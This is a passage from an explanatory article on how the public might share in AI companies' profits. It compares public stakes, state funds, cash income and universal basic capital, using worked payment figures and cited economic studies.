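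A government with a large stake would also gain from high AI prices. In the earlier example of a sole seller with three groups of customers, the company earned $10,450 a month in profit, and a 5% public stake would collect about $520 of it. With competition, the stake would earn nothing, but customers would keep $26,450 a month instead of $9,000. A government that depended on its dividends might be slower to break up a monopoly, and people would then receive a small income from the stake while paying more for AI.

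The United States already has something like a stake in companies, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. If a company earns $100 before tax, a 5% shareholder has a claim on about $4 of the $79 that is left. Congress could raise the same amount by increasing the tax rate from 21% to about 25%. A shareholder has two advantages over a tax collector. It owns part of the company's expected future profits from the first day, and it keeps that share if the company moves its business abroad.

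### What a 5% stake would pay

The yearly payment to each adult would be

payment = s × V × y / N

where s is the public's share of the companies, V is their total value, y is the percentage of the fund that it pays out each year, and N is the number of adults. The United States has about 270 million adults. A payout of 4% is a little higher than Norway's 3%. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion, so OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.82 trillion at their most recent private valuations.

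| Public stake | Combined value of the companies | Stake per adult | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.82 trillion | $336 | $13 |
| 5% | $18.2 trillion | $3,365 | $135 |
| 50% | $1.82 trillion | $3,365 | $135 |
| 50% | $18.2 trillion | $33,650 | $1,350 |

At current values, a 5% stake in both companies would pay each adult less per year than one month of a basic AI subscription costs. A 50% stake would pay only slightly more than Alaska's 2025 dividend, even if the companies' value rose tenfold. For a 5% stake to pay every adult $12,000 a year, the companies would have to be worth about $1,600 trillion, more than 13 times the world's yearly output.

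The table assumes that the companies donate the shares, that doing so does not lower the shares' value, and that the fund can sell them for cash. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not intend to pay dividends, so a fund holding its shares would have to sell some every year. If the shares' value grew by less than 4% a year, the fund would gradually shrink.

A fund limited to companies that build AI models might also own the wrong assets. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which every product needs both physical capital and instructions, which can come from people or from AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions and they become plentiful, the machinery that carries them out, including computers and robots, becomes the scarce input, and its owners receive nearly all income. On this view, shares in chipmakers,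 data centres and robot factories would be worth more to the public than shares in OpenAI. A stake in the whole stock market would be safer than trying to pick the companies that will profit.

### Cash, shares or a state fund

After deciding how much to redistribute, a government would still have to decide who should own the assets. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare three main choices. The government could tax private owners and pay everyone a cash income, hold shares itself in a fund like Alaska's or Norway's, or give each citizen shares, which economists call universal basic capital.

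| | Who owns the assets | How citizens can influence companies | If a company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Private owners | By electing governments that tax and regulate | The government may lose the revenue |
| State fund | The state | By electing the government that votes the shares | The fund keeps its dividends |
| Capital grant | Each citizen | By voting their own shares | Citizens keep their dividends |

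Suppose each method pays $5,000 a year, and a new government wants to stop the payments. It could end the cash income by changing the budget. With a state fund, it could keep the dividends and spend them on something else, much as Alaska's governor cut the payment in 2016. To stop the income from a capital grant, it would have to take property from millions of shareholders, which would be more difficult and much harder to hide.

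Trammell and Ho think the worry about cash may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country has for generations supported large numbers of people whose work has little market value, above all the elderly. But pensioners have working children, and most pensioners once worked themselves. Such support would be less certain to survive if almost everyone depended on it and a small group paid for it.

A weakness of capital grants is that people can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money immediately and sold their vouchers cheaply, others put them into investment funds that collapsed, and a few buyers ended up with valuable companies. A government could ban sales, at least for some years, but citizens would then have less of the control that justified giving them shares instead of cash. A state fund avoids this problem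 and can also buy into private companies that small investors cannot.

At one extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens who own machines physical switches that could shut those machines down. The switches would give these owners leverage, much as strikes do for workers. They accept that the switches would be immensely risky if badly designed. The other extreme is philanthropy, with rich owners continuing to give because other rich owners expect it of them. That might work for a while, but one shock or a new agreement among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

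Growiec and colleagues favour either capital grants or a basic income that is funded by a tax on capital income and rises with that income. Tying the payment to capital income matters a great deal in a fast-growing economy. Suppose average income is $100,000 per adult, 80% of it goes to capital, and a 25% tax on capital income gives everyone $20,000. If the economy then triples, the same tax gives everyone $60,000. A payment fixed at $20,000 would fall from 20% of average income to less than 7%, even if politicians never voted to cut it.

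A 25% tax on all capital income is a far larger claim than 5% of two companies, and it would also apply to the owners of data centres and robots. Growiec and colleagues assume that people keep control of AI. They also point out that a country's people lose income that goes to foreign owners just as they would lose income that an uncontrolled AI kept. An American fund would send nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American model. The Philippines could not require OpenAI to give it a share of the company, though it could tax sales of AI within its borders.
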